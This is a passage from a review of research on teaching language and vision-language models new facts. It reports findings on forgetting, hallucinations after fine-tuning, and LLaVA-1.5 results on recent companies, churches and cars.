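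Later work on text models fits this account. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly damaged what it had learned about others in pretraining, while it learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing old facts back into the training data helped only partly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

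#### New facts about things in photographs

A vision-language model has to learn what a new thing looks like as well as facts about it.

*When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 on recent subjects. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the share of responses that contained the correct answer from 1% to 29% for companies, from 0% to 27% for church buildings and from 0% to 7% for cars. Text-only retrieval did worse than fine-tuning on companies (4%) and church buildings (8%), perhaps because a question about "this church" doesn't include a name to search for.

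*Keep the General, Inject the Specific* (2025) notes that research on adding knowledge to these models is still limited. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model absorbs new or updated facts, keeps its old abilities and gives consistent answers to text and images. Consistency matters because of the recall gap described earlier, in which a model taught a fact in text may not recall it when the question includes a photograph instead of a name.
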